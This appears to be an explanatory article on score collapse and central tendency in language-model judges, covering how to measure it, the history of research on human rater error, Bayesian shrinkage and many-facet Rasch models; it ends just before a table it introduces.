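# Score collapse and central tendency in language model evaluators

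## What score collapse is and how to measure it

Score collapse is a fault in which a language model judge's scores vary much less than the quality of the items it scores, so that items of different quality get the same score. A language model judge (also called an evaluator, or LLM-as-a-judge) is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, or other texts. Researchers and developers use judges to grade chatbot answers, student essays, translations and clinical material, mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. They usually use the scores for a further purpose, such as ranking models on a benchmark, filtering training data, rewarding a model during training, or choosing one answer from several candidates.

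The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes judging as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidates and $R$ is the result. With one candidate, the judge does pointwise scoring, which means giving the candidate a number, for instance from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. With two, it does pairwise comparison, naming the better one or declaring a tie. Judging a longer list is called listwise judging.

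Many pointwise prompts include a rubric, which describes what an item must do to earn each score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that scoring with a rubric is something like answering a multiple-choice question, because the judge picks one option from a list. They found that judges favour options at particular positions in that list, so a score can depend on the rubric's layout as well as on the item.

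### Four patterns

Collapse takes several forms, and one judge may show more than one of them.

- Central tendency: scores crowd around the middle of the scale, so weak items get too much and strong items too little. The term comes from research on human raters. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, gives its opposite as extremity, the habit of scoring near the ends.
- Ceiling concentration: scores crowd at or near the top of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares the scores that several judges gave, from 1 to 10, to the same candidate solutions of research-level mathematics problems. The GPT-OSS judges used a broad part of the scale, while the scores of the Qwen3 judges piled up near 10.
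- One dominant number: a particular score turns up far more often than the items warrant, wherever on the scale it lies. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, call this numerical bias.
- Excess ties: the judge gives equal scores, or explicit tie verdicts, to many pairs of items that differ in quality. This can happen without any crowding in one place. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 model responses from 0 to 100. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and between 74.7% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five.

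A judge that gives most translations an 8 on a 0–9 scale shows both ceiling concentration and a dominant number, and it will produce many ties. The errors depend on where the scores cluster. A judge whose scores cluster in the middle rates weak items too high and strong items too low, so its average can be exactly right. If the scores cluster at the top, the average will usually be too high, with most of the error on weak items.

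### Severity, noise and items that really are alike

Severity is how low a rater scores on average compared with others, and its opposite is leniency. Severity concerns where scores fall on the scale, whereas collapse concerns how spread out they are. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an example with five AI-written case summaries. A worker with paralegal experience scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, and a model judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge is four points more severe, but its scores have not collapsed, since they are as far apart as the worker's. Still, if 7 means "usable as it stands", the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

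Real judges differ a good deal in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores spanned 219 points, although each model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A judge can also be close to human raters on average but accept more responses than they do. In Lyu and Thompson's data on workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, the judge GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average. But its scores bunched near the acceptance threshold, and it accepted 78.4% of the responses, while workers accepted 61.1%.

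Random noise is a separate fault, in which the judge gives the same item different scores on different runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), each judge scored each response ten times, with some randomness in how its output was sampled. Even for the most stable judges, 20 to 30% of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. Noise does more damage when a judge's scores have collapsed into a narrow band, because small changes can then reorder them.

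Repeating the scoring reveals noise but not collapse, because a judge that gives every item a 4 will produce the same scores each time. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much judges' verdicts change when the prompt is reworded, and a reviewer objected that a judge that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. The revised paper therefore checks how varied each judge's verdicts were, and no judge gave the same answer every time. A judge can also be highly repeatable but agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B score each of 300 responses three times. The three scores were identical for 97.3% of the responses, but the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another.

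Noise in the human scores can also make a sound judge's scores look compressed. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Regression to the mean can inflate these gaps. Some essays land in the weakest fifth partly because their human grader was harsh, so any independent second score would tend to be higher. Sunkavalli addresses this by sorting the essays by one human rater's scores and measuring the judge against a second rater's. On four sets of English essays that had two raters, the compression remained on two sets, was absent on one and reversed on the last. The figures from the Brazilian essays are therefore best read as upper bounds on the compression.

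A judge may also give tied scores because the items are alike in quality. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that experts gave equal scores to between 42% and 53% of pairs of machine translations, depending on the languages. In most of the tied pairs, neither translation contained an error. A judge that tied half of such pairs might therefore be scoring them correctly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge on answers to chatbot prompts. The judge tied about 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied only 16%. A tie rate, like most of the measures below, means little without a human or other reference figure for comparison.

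### The measures, on ten responses

Suppose that ten responses have these scores on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The judge gave the four weakest responses one score and the other six another. The usual descriptive measures are as follows.

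| Measure | Human scores | Judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mode share | 20% | 60% |
| Entropy | 2.32 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Tied pairs, out of 45 | 5 | 21 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.49 |
| Excess kurtosis | −1.30 | −1.83 |

Mode share is the proportion of items that receive the judge's most frequent score. It is the easiest measure to explain, but it can understate collapse because it depends on only one value. A judge that gave half of all items a 7 and the other half an 8 would have a mode share of 50%, even though it used only two of ten possible scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework for rating harm in medical AI answers, adds the number of distinct scores and the combined share of the three most frequent ones.

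That framework also uses Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$, where $p_v$ is the proportion of items with score $v$. Entropy is zero when every item gets the same score and reaches $\log_2 K$ when the judge uses $K$ scores equally often. The effective number of levels is $2^H$, which here is 1.96 for the judge and 5 for the humans.

Gondara and colleagues prefer a related measure, $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where the sum is the chance that two scores drawn at random are equal. For the judge in the example, this gives 1/0.52, or 1.92 levels. In their experiment, scores on a 0–100 scale were equivalent to between 7 and 12 equally used levels, depending on the judge and the formula, or two to three times as many as on a 1–5 scale. Counting distinct values would have given a much higher number, because a value used twice counts as much as one used thousands of times.

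The entropy and the effective number of levels do not depend on where the scores lie on the scale or whether they are right. A judge that gives only 3s and 4s, equally often, has the same entropy (one bit) as a judge that gives only 1s and 5s, equally often. A judge that picks scores uniformly at random has the highest possible entropy. *No-Harm-Jury* treats higher entropy as finer discrimination, which is correct only if the scores also track quality.

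The tie rate is the proportion of pairs that receive equal scores or an explicit tie verdict. The judge tied 21 of 45 pairs, or 47%, compared with 11% for the humans. This measure is the closest to practical use, since a tie doesn't help anyone choose between two answers. But it is easy to lower without improving the judge. Scores of 3.41 and 3.43 avoid a tie with hardly any spread, and random noise breaks ties without adding information.

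The standard-deviation ratio is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human scores. It is 0.35 in this example, and a ratio well below 1 indicates compression. However, noise raises the ratio, and a judge that chose between 1 and 5 by coin toss would have a ratio of 1.41 here.

The calibration slope is how much the judge's score rises, on average, when the human score rises by one point. It comes from an ordinary regression of the judge's scores on the human ones, and here it is 0.30. The slope equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by the standard-deviation ratio (0.87 × 0.35), so a low slope can mean either narrow scores or widely spread scores that have little to do with quality. The ratio distinguishes the two cases. Errors in the human scores also lower the slope. For example, if only 80% of the variance in those scores reflects real quality, a perfect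 judge would have a slope of 0.8.

A single slope also averages over the whole scale, and trouble at the ends can disappear in it. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score drawings of clocks, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than that of an image model trained for the task. Yet it gave the top score to just 22% of the drawings that deserved it. For this reason they also report the errors separately for each true score, which is probably the most informative display when there are enough items at every level. (Psychometric rater models have their own indices of centrality.)

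Kurtosis is harder to interpret. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised deviations from the mean, minus 3, which makes it zero for a normal distribution. Sato and colleagues chose it to compare models before and after alignment training because, in their view, variance and the interquartile range describe overall narrowness and not concentration around a specific value. Excess kurtosis is high when almost all scores are the same and a few differ. For example, nine scores of 4 and one of 3 give a value of 5.1.

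But kurtosis depends heavily on the tails of the distribution, and a judge that splits its scores between two values has almost no tails. In the example, the collapsed judge has lower kurtosis than the humans, so this measure would wrongly rank it as less concentrated. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* warns against treating kurtosis as simple peakedness and notes that it reaches its lowest possible value, −2, when a judge uses exactly two scores equally often. If a judge gives every item the same score, kurtosis is undefined because the formula divides by zero. High kurtosis is therefore some evidence that one score dominates, but low kurtosis is not evidence against collapse.

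### Why a good correlation can hide collapse

The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87, which would normally count as strong agreement. The coefficient divides out each set's standard deviation, so compression alone cannot lower it. A judge that answered 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 where humans gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would have a perfect correlation. Severity does not affect the correlation either, which is why *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, also reports the average size of the errors.

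The correlation in the example falls because the judge gives the same score to responses that humans scored differently, but the loss is surprisingly small. The judge splits the responses into two groups near the middle of the quality range, which preserves much of the linear association. Even a judge that split them between human scores of 4 and 5, giving eight responses a 3 and two a 4, would reach a correlation of 0.71.

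Someone who used the first judge to pick the best response would find six candidates tied at the top. A random choice among them would yield one of the two best responses a third of the time.

Error measures with a tolerance are no better at detecting score collapse. The judge in the example is within one point of the human score on eight out of ten responses. Its average absolute error is 1.0, compared with 1.2 for a judge that gave every response a 3. In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 came within one point on 92% of the drawings and the trained image model on 91%, even though GPT-5 tended to avoid the top score.

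A correlation computed over all answers can also overstate how well a judge distinguishes answers to the same prompt. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts drew better answers than others from every model. When the judge had to choose the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Sato and colleagues caution that a skewed judge may correlate well with human scores that happen to cluster in the same range as its own, then do worse on data where the human scores don't.

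How well rank correlations reveal score collapse depends on how they treat ties. Spearman's coefficient gives tied items their average rank and then applies Pearson's formula, which in the example again gives 0.87. Kendall's tau compares pairs of items. Humans order 40 of the 45 pairs, and the judge orders 24 of those the same way, reverses none and ties 16. The $\tau_a$ variant subtracts reversals from agreements and divides by all 45 pairs, which gives 0.53. The more common $\tau_b$ divides the same difference by $\sqrt{24 \times 40}$, the geometric mean of the number of pairs that each side orders, and gives 0.77. A variant from a 2013 machine-translation competition leaves out every tied pair and gives a perfect 1.0.

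The choice between $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ can reverse a conclusion about which scoring format is best. Gondara and colleagues compared five formats, including a bare accept-or-reject verdict. The verdict ranked best by $\tau_b$ under two of their three judges, but last by $\tau_a$ under two of the three. It left the top score tied in 77 to 78% of prompts, so a system using it to pick the best response would mostly have been choosing at random among tied responses. For that use, $\tau_a$ is the better measure.

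None of these coefficients gives a judge credit for a tie that humans also gave. Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that does, counting correct orderings and correct ties as a share of all pairs, or 29 of 45 (64%) in the example. Lyu and Thompson use only the pairs that humans order and award half a point when the judge ties them, which gives 80%. They report this figure with the judge's coverage, the share of those pairs that it orders (here 60%). Coverage matters most for judges that give nearly the same score to everything. Llama-3.3-70B ordered only 5.1% of the pairs in their data. It was right on 63.1% of those, but with ties at half a point its accuracy was 50.7%, about the same as chance.

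Pearson's, Spearman's and most versions of Kendall's coefficient are undefined when a judge gives every item the same score. Evaluations that compute a correlation for each source text and then average them usually drop the undefined cases, which rewards collapse. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a machine-translation metric's finely graded scores into a few buckets. On many hard texts, all the translations then had the same score, so those texts were dropped from the average and the metric's reported $\tau_b$ rose substantially.

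## What a century of research on human raters found

Psychologists first found central tendency in judgements of size and duration. Early experimenters noticed that people overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. They called the length in between, where the average error is zero, the indifference point. Several of them thought it was a fixed property of the body and tried to link it to the pulse, breathing or the swing of the leg.

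Hollingworth (1913), in *Experimental Studies in Judgment*, reprints a 1910 paper showing that the point toward which judgments shift depends on the set of items. Ten students at Barnard College looked at a grey square for five seconds, waited five seconds, and then picked the square of the same size from 30 on a wall. Each series contained five sizes. After every series, Hollingworth dropped the smallest square and added a larger one, so a given square was first the largest in its series and eventually the smallest. When the 7 cm square was the largest, the students' choices were on average 0.21 cm too small. When it was the smallest, they were 0.31 cm too large. For the 11 cm square, the average error rose from 0.31 to 1.31 cm. Most of the errors are positive because people tend to overestimate squares in general. In a second experiment, Hollingworth added larger squares without removing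 the small ones, and the average overestimate of the 5 cm square grew from 0.08 to 1.08 cm.

Hollingworth called this the central tendency of judgment. He thought that observers adapt to the median of a series, come to expect it, and partly substitute it for what they see, but he conceded that the tendency "seems explicable only in terms of itself". In these experiments, judgments shifted towards the middle of the items that the observers had seen. Later writers on rating mostly use the term for a preference for the middle of the response scale. The two middles are the same only if the average item deserves a middling score.

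### From perception to rating errors

*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), a review of how psychologists judge the quality of ratings, traces the idea of central tendency in personnel research to Kingsbury (1922), who listed a "fear of making distinctions" among raters' faults but did not try to measure it. J. P. Guilford made the most systematic early attempt to define and quantify rating errors in his textbook *Psychometric Methods* (1954). According to Finley's (1975) review of employee rating methods, Guilford suggested that central tendency occurs because raters hesitate to give extreme scores to people whose work they do not know well.

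By the late 1970s researchers were using the same words for different things. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from three applied psychology journals and found that few used the term "central tendency". Most referred to restriction of range, meaning that the ratings fail to separate people who perform differently. Textbooks treated the two terms as synonyms, and a typical definition was rating everyone around the "middle" or mean of the scale. But the middle and the mean are the same only when a rater's average score falls at the midpoint of the scale. A supervisor who gives nearly everyone 6 out of 7 is rating close to their own mean but well above the middle.

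Saal and colleagues therefore proposed using "central tendency" only for ratings that cluster around the midpoint and "restriction of range" for ratings that cluster anywhere on the scale. Central tendency is then one form of restricted range, and the clustering that language model researchers see near the top of the scale is another. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, still use the narrower sense of clustering around the midpoint, and their statistical model places raters on a continuum from centrality to extremity.

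The measures were as inconsistent as the definitions. Different researchers used the standard deviation of the ratings, their kurtosis, the distance of the mean from the midpoint, or a significance test for differences between the people rated. Only the distance from the midpoint concerns central tendency in the narrow sense, and it is a poor measure by itself. If half the raters are harsh and half are generous, the overall mean can fall at the midpoint even though nobody gave a middling score.

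A workplace study by Downey, Lahey and Saal shows how much the result depends on the choice of statistic. Police sergeants rated their subordinates' job performance on two forms. On the graphic scale, they marked a point on a line. On the mixed standard scale, they compared each officer with descriptions of good, average and poor work in jumbled order. Ratings on the mixed form were less spread out and nearer the midpoint. The graphic form therefore showed less central tendency by standard deviation, while kurtosis showed no difference between the two. Judged by its mean, which was nearer the midpoint, the mixed form did better on leniency but worse on central tendency.

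Even an unusually small standard deviation in one rater's scores is ambiguous, as Yue (2011) points out in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effect Using Simulation Methods and Rasch Measurement Analysis*. The rater may be avoiding the extremes or may be more accurate than colleagues. A more specific sign of centrality, according to Yue, is that the rater overrates weak performers and underrates strong ones, but a researcher can see this only with some other estimate of how good the performances were.

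### Engelhard's compositions

The best-known finding of central tendency in essay scoring comes from *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition* (Engelhard, 1994). The study used a random sample of 264 compositions from the 1990 eighth-grade writing test in the US state of Georgia. Fifteen raters had scored them on four-category scales, and a validity committee had also scored them. The statistical model estimated each rater's severity together with each student's writing competence.

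About 80% of the ratings were in the two middle categories, and Engelhard concluded that central tendency was present. The raters also differed significantly in severity. Two showed a halo effect, meaning they seemed to score every criterion based on their general impression of the composition. The raw scores also had a restricted range, but this was less evident in the competence estimates, which adjust for the raters.

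The 80% figure suggests an error but doesn't prove one. It is higher than the 50% that would result if raters used all four categories equally, but there is no particular reason why a quarter of eighth-graders should write at each level. Suppose that writing competence is normally distributed and that the standards for the bottom and top categories lie 1.28 standard deviations below and above the mean. A perfectly accurate rater would then put 80% of compositions in the middle two categories. A reader cannot use the share of middle scores alone to tell that rater from one who avoids the end categories, just as a high tie rate means little without a reference figure.

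### Why raters might avoid the ends

Reviews and textbooks offer several explanations, mostly without experiments that distinguish between them. The oldest is caution, which Kingsbury's phrase suggests. Finley also mentions raters who do not want to risk an extreme rating. A cautious rater may be sure that a piece of work is excellent and still give it a 4.

In Guilford's explanation, raters lack the information to tell whether the work is excellent, so there is no such gap between opinion and score. Low effort has the same result, because a rater who has barely looked at the work can finish quickly, and with few large errors, by giving everyone a middle score. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a recent textbook chapter on workplace appraisal, lists limited experience with the employee, laziness and fear of discriminating among employees together, as if each were a sufficient explanation.

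Raters may also avoid extreme scores because they might have to defend them. A supervisor who gives a 1 may face an angry employee, and one who gives a 5 may have to justify it to a superior, but hardly anyone has to explain a 3. There is some evidence that consequences change ratings. Finley reports that Taylor and Wherry (1951) found higher ratings when the purpose was recruitment and placement than when it was only research. However, those ratings rose rather than moving towards the middle. Low scores seem harder to defend than high ones, so the need to defend scores explains leniency better than it explains central tendency.

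These explanations lead to different predictions. Better information should widen the range of scores given by a rater who lacked it but have little effect on a cautious rater, while anonymity should widen the cautious rater's range and have little effect on the rater who lacked information.

### Shrinkage as the best estimate

The information account has a mathematical version, in which a rater who wants to be as accurate as possible should avoid the ends of the scale. Let $q$ be the true quality of an item, and suppose that quality varies across items with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$. The rater forms an impression $x = q + e$, where $e$ is random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$, unrelated to $q$. The rater could report $x$ as it stands, or report $m$ for every item, or settle on something in between:

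$$\hat q = m + w(x - m)$$

The average squared error of this estimate is $(1-w)^2\sigma_q^2 + w^2\sigma_e^2$. The first term is the price of ignoring real differences, and the second is the price of believing the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

which is the share of the variance in the impressions that is real. If both quality and error are normally distributed, no other formula, linear or not, has a smaller average squared error. The estimate is also what Bayes' rule gives for the expected quality, with $m$ as the mean of the rater's prior belief.

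On a scale of 1 to 5 with $m = 3$, if only a fifth of the variance in a rater's impressions reflects real differences between items, the best estimate for an item that looks like a 5 is 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4. The best estimate for one that looks like a 1 is 2.6. If the form accepts only whole numbers, every item gets a 3 because all the estimates round to it.

| Real share of variance, $w$ | Range of best estimates | Scores after rounding |
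|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Below $w = 0.25$ the rater always chooses the middle category, and only at $w = 0.75$ does the rater start to use the top and bottom categories. So even a fairly well-informed rater may never give a 1 or a 5.

The estimates shrink towards the prior mean, which need not be the midpoint. A rater who expects good work, with $m = 4$ and $w = 0.2$, has best estimates between 3.4 and 4.2, nearly all of which round to 4. Shrinkage can therefore make ratings cluster near the top of the scale even when the rater is not trying to be kind.

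### Evidence for and against the Bayesian reading

*Why Do Categories Affect Stimulus Judgment?* (Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea, 2000) proposed this formula to explain Hollingworth's effect. In its category adjustment model, people remember an item imperfectly and combine the memory with what they have learned about the whole set. Participants reproduced the fatness of drawn fish, the greyness of squares and the lengths of lines. Each task was run with four distributions of items, and the answers leaned towards the centre of the distribution.

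The model also predicts that repeated estimates of one item should vary less when the items are more alike, because $w$ is smaller. For lines in the central part of the range, the standard deviation of the errors was 51 pixels when the lengths clustered around the mean and 60 when they were spread evenly. For long lines, it was 52 pixels when participants saw only long lines and 78 when they saw the full range. A similar comparison for short lines showed no difference.

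Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated the line experiment with 41 participants, who each made 192 judgements. They too found the predicted difference in variability in two of the three comparisons, but this time it appeared for the short lines and not the long ones. They then analysed individual judgements instead of averages. The judgements leaned towards the last few lines the participant had seen, not towards the running average of all the lines so far. Duffy and Smith also found no sign that participants learned the distribution over the session and used it. Averaged data cannot distinguish a pull towards recent lines from a pull towards the running average, because the last few lines are a noisy sample of the whole set.

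Hollingworth's own results also fit the Bayesian account imperfectly. He reported that the effect disappeared as the interval between judgements grew. If a longer interval only blurred the memory of the item, the pull towards other items should become stronger. He thought the expectation wore off too, which could reconcile his results with the account but would make the account harder to test. The pull is well established, but the claim that people weight the other items optimally is in some doubt.

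Applying this to language models is an inference. A judge that cannot tell whether a proof is correct might give it the score that such proofs usually get, and its scores would then spread out if it were given a reference solution. But most judges see each item in a separate prompt, so any expectation about the usual score would have to come from training or the prompt, rather than from recent items as in the line experiment. A model's scores also may not minimise squared error. If it outputs its most probable score, its scores could be even more concentrated than the formula implies.

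### Is central tendency an error?

Shrinkage is the right choice for someone who wants the most accurate estimate of each item. With $w = 0.2$, the raw impressions have an average squared error of $4\sigma_q^2$, and the shrunken estimates have one of $0.8\sigma_q^2$. Items with an estimate of 3.4 have an average true quality of 3.4. This ideal rater's calibration slope equals $w$, so a low slope is not a reason to reject the estimates. The rater will overrate weak items and underrate strong ones, as Yue's central raters do, and could avoid this only by making larger errors overall.

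Shrinking every score by the same formula preserves their order, but rounding the shrunken scores may not. When every estimate rounds to 3, the average squared error rises only from $0.8\sigma_q^2$ to $\sigma_q^2$, but the scores can no longer be used to rank the items. A rater whose employer checks only the size of the errors has little reason to care about losing the ranking, though an employer who is choosing whom to promote needs it.

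Shrinkage also causes trouble when several people rate the same item. Suppose five raters, each with $w = 0.2$ and independent errors, report their own best estimates. The average of those estimates moves only 0.2 points for each one-point change in the mean impression. But five impressions together are more reliable than one, so the best weight for their mean is 0.56. Averaging the estimates in effect counts the prior five times. The panel would do better to average the raters' raw impressions and shrink the result once. Shrinkage raises a question of fairness too, because a strong candidate loses more with a poorly informed rater than with a well-informed one.

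The rational account does not justify all compression of scores. If a rater shrinks its scores by the right amount, a one-point rise in its score should go with a one-point rise in average true quality. If true quality rises by more than that, the rater has compressed too much. In the earlier example of ten responses, those the judge scored 3 had an average human score of 1.5, and those it scored 4 averaged 4.0. One point on the judge's scale corresponded to 2.5 points on the human scale, which is far more compression than uncertainty could justify.

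### Training, wording and forced distributions

Finley thought careful training was the most promising remedy for central tendency, partly because the error seemed typical of inexperienced raters. Training in general has had mixed results. According to *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), strong rater effects can persist despite strict quality control, and attempts to train judges may fail.

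Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, studied a German language test for foreign university applicants. The 29 raters of the writing section were experienced teachers who had met strict selection criteria, and the test's organisers trained and monitored them. They were fairly consistent individually, yet the gap between the harshest and the most lenient was about a third as wide as the gap between the best and the worst of the 1,359 examinees. This is evidence about severity, and training might work better on centrality. Still, it agrees with McNamara's (1996) advice, which Eckes quotes, to train raters to be consistent with themselves, accept that stable differences will remain, and compensate for them afterwards. A rater who gives nearly everything a 3 can be very consistent, so for centrality the compensation would matter more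 than the training.

Training raters to avoid one error can also make their ratings worse in another way. Saal and colleagues cite results from Borman (1975) in which raters who had learned to avoid the halo effect agreed less with one another, though their ratings may have been more accurate.

Another approach is to change the scale. Bingham and Freyd, in the early handbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, advise that on a five-phrase scale the second and fourth phrases should be closer in meaning to the middle one than to the extremes. Raters then find it easier to leave the middle, and the ratings spread out. In their example, 100 college students rated their own readiness to confide in others. The ratings had a fairly normal distribution, which Bingham and Freyd took as a sign that the phrases were well chosen. This shows only that the students used the scale, since the distribution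 could have been the same if half the ratings were wrong.

Forced distributions fix the share of each score in advance. One common scheme gives a 5 to the top 10% of people, a 4 to the next 20%, a 3 to the middle 40%, a 2 to the next 20% and a 1 to the rest. This eliminates central tendency and differences in severity between raters, because every rater must use the same distribution. But it also imposes that distribution on groups whose performance is distributed differently. Finley's main criticism of ranking methods is that they can create a normal distribution where the real one is skewed, for instance in a unit whose weak workers have already left. Somebody competent must then get a 1, though the same person might have got a 3 in a weaker unit.

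If raters have an order in mind, a forced distribution is useful because it reveals differences that rounding would have hidden. But it gives them no new information about the work. When their impressions are mostly noise, it spreads that noise across the whole scale, and the average error can be larger than if they had given everyone a 3.

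## Rater models and what audits of language models with them show

The share of middle scores in a set of ratings depends on both the work being rated and the raters. Psychometricians separate the two with statistical models that estimate the quality of the work and each rater's habits from the same scores. One of the most widely used is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989 and Engelhard applied to the Georgia compositions. Several studies from 2026 fit it to the scores of language model judges.

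### The many-facet Rasch model

The model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores. If a rater is deciding between a 3 and a 4 for an essay's organisation, the odds of the 4 are its probability divided by the probability of the 3, and the model predicts the natural logarithm of those odds. A log-odds of 0 means the two scores are equally likely. At 1 the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one, and at 2 it is 7.4 times as likely.

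A better essay raises the log-odds, while a harder criterion or a more severe rater lowers them. Some steps on the scale are also harder to reach than others, whoever is rating. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, write this as

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

where $P_{nijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives examinee $n$ the score $k$ on criterion $i$. The examinee's ability is $\theta_n$, the criterion's difficulty is $\beta_i$, the rater's severity is $\alpha_j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between scores $k-1$ and $k$. All four are in the same unit, the logit.

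The first three terms combine into a net ability, $\theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j$. On a scale of 1 to 4 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, an essay with a net ability of 2 has log-odds of 3, 2 and 1 for the three steps. If a score of 1 has a relative likelihood of 1, then a 2 has $e^3 = 20.1$, a 3 has $e^{3+2} = 148.4$ and a 4 has $e^{3+2+1} = 403.4$. These add up to 572.9, so the probability of a 4 is 403.4/572.9, or 0.70.

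The software estimates abilities and severities, which can't be observed directly, by finding values that make the actual scores probable. This requires overlap between raters. If two raters have no essays in common and no chain of other raters connects them, low scores from one could mean either a harsh rater or weak essays. Researchers have to plan for this in human studies because each rater can read only some of the essays, but in a study of language models they can have every judge score every item.

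### A weight for centrality

Raters in this model differ only in severity, and a severe rater gives lower scores to strong and weak essays alike. A central rater gives lower scores to strong essays but higher scores to weak ones. Jin and Wang (2018) allowed for this by multiplying the thresholds by a weight $\omega_j$ for each rater:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \omega_j\tau_k$$

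A weight above 1 moves the outer thresholds further out, so an essay has to be more extreme to get an end score. A weight below 1 moves them in and describes a rater who favours end scores. If every weight is 1, the equation reduces to the original model. The probabilities for the essay with a net ability of 2 are as follows.

| Weight | Thresholds | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Average score |
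|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 3.67 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.40 |
| 3 | −3, 0, 3 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 3.15 |

For an equally weak essay, with a net ability of −2, the probabilities are the mirror image, and the average score rises from 1.33 to 1.60 and then 1.85.

Noise also pulls average scores towards the middle. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that models of severity and response style still assume that all raters are equally consistent. Their more general model gives each rater separate thresholds and a separate discrimination, which multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. In the example, halving the discrimination while keeping the weight at 1 gives the strong essay an average score of 3.36, almost the same as with a weight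 of 2. But for a middling essay, with a net ability of 0, the noisy rater gives a score of 1 or 4 in 38% of cases and the central rater in only 12%. A model without a discrimination term could therefore miss centrality in a judge whose scores are also noisy.

The weight can also describe scores that crowd together away from the middle of the scale, if severity changes with it. For a judge that gives nearly everything an 8 out of 10, a high weight widens the range of quality that earns each inner score, and leniency moves most items into the range for an 8. In a mild case from Eckes and Jin's first study, the rater with the highest weight, 1.44, was also the most lenient and averaged 4.52 on a scale that ended at 5. A judge that gives nearly everything the top score, however, is modeled only as very lenient. Neither parameter captures a preference for particular numbers, such as multiples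 of five, so a researcher would need separate thresholds for each judge to detect it.

### Three indirect indices, and the trouble with infit

Much of the usual software estimates a rater's severity but not centrality. Researchers have therefore looked for centrality in the residuals, which are the differences between a rater's actual scores and the scores the severity-only model predicts.

The oldest index, infit, is the sum of a rater's squared residuals divided by the sum the model predicts from chance variation. Its expected value is 1. A rater who nearly always gives middle scores looks too predictable, so researchers treated values below about 0.75 as a sign of centrality.

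The residual–expected correlation is more direct. In the example, a model of typical raters predicts 3.67 for the strong essay and 1.33 for the weak one, but a rater with a weight of 3 gives them 3.15 and 1.85 on average. The residuals are about −0.51 and +0.51. They fall as the predictions rise, so the correlation is negative. A common cut-off is −0.30.

For the last index, a researcher estimates thresholds separately for each rater and calculates their standard deviation. It is three times as large with a weight of 3 as with a weight of 1.

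Jin and Eckes tested the indices on simulated scores from 25 raters whose true weights were known. Each rater scored four criteria, two easy and two hard, and the difficulty gap between the two pairs varied. The table gives the average correlation of each index with the true weights. This correlation should be strongly positive for the spread of thresholds and strongly negative for the others.

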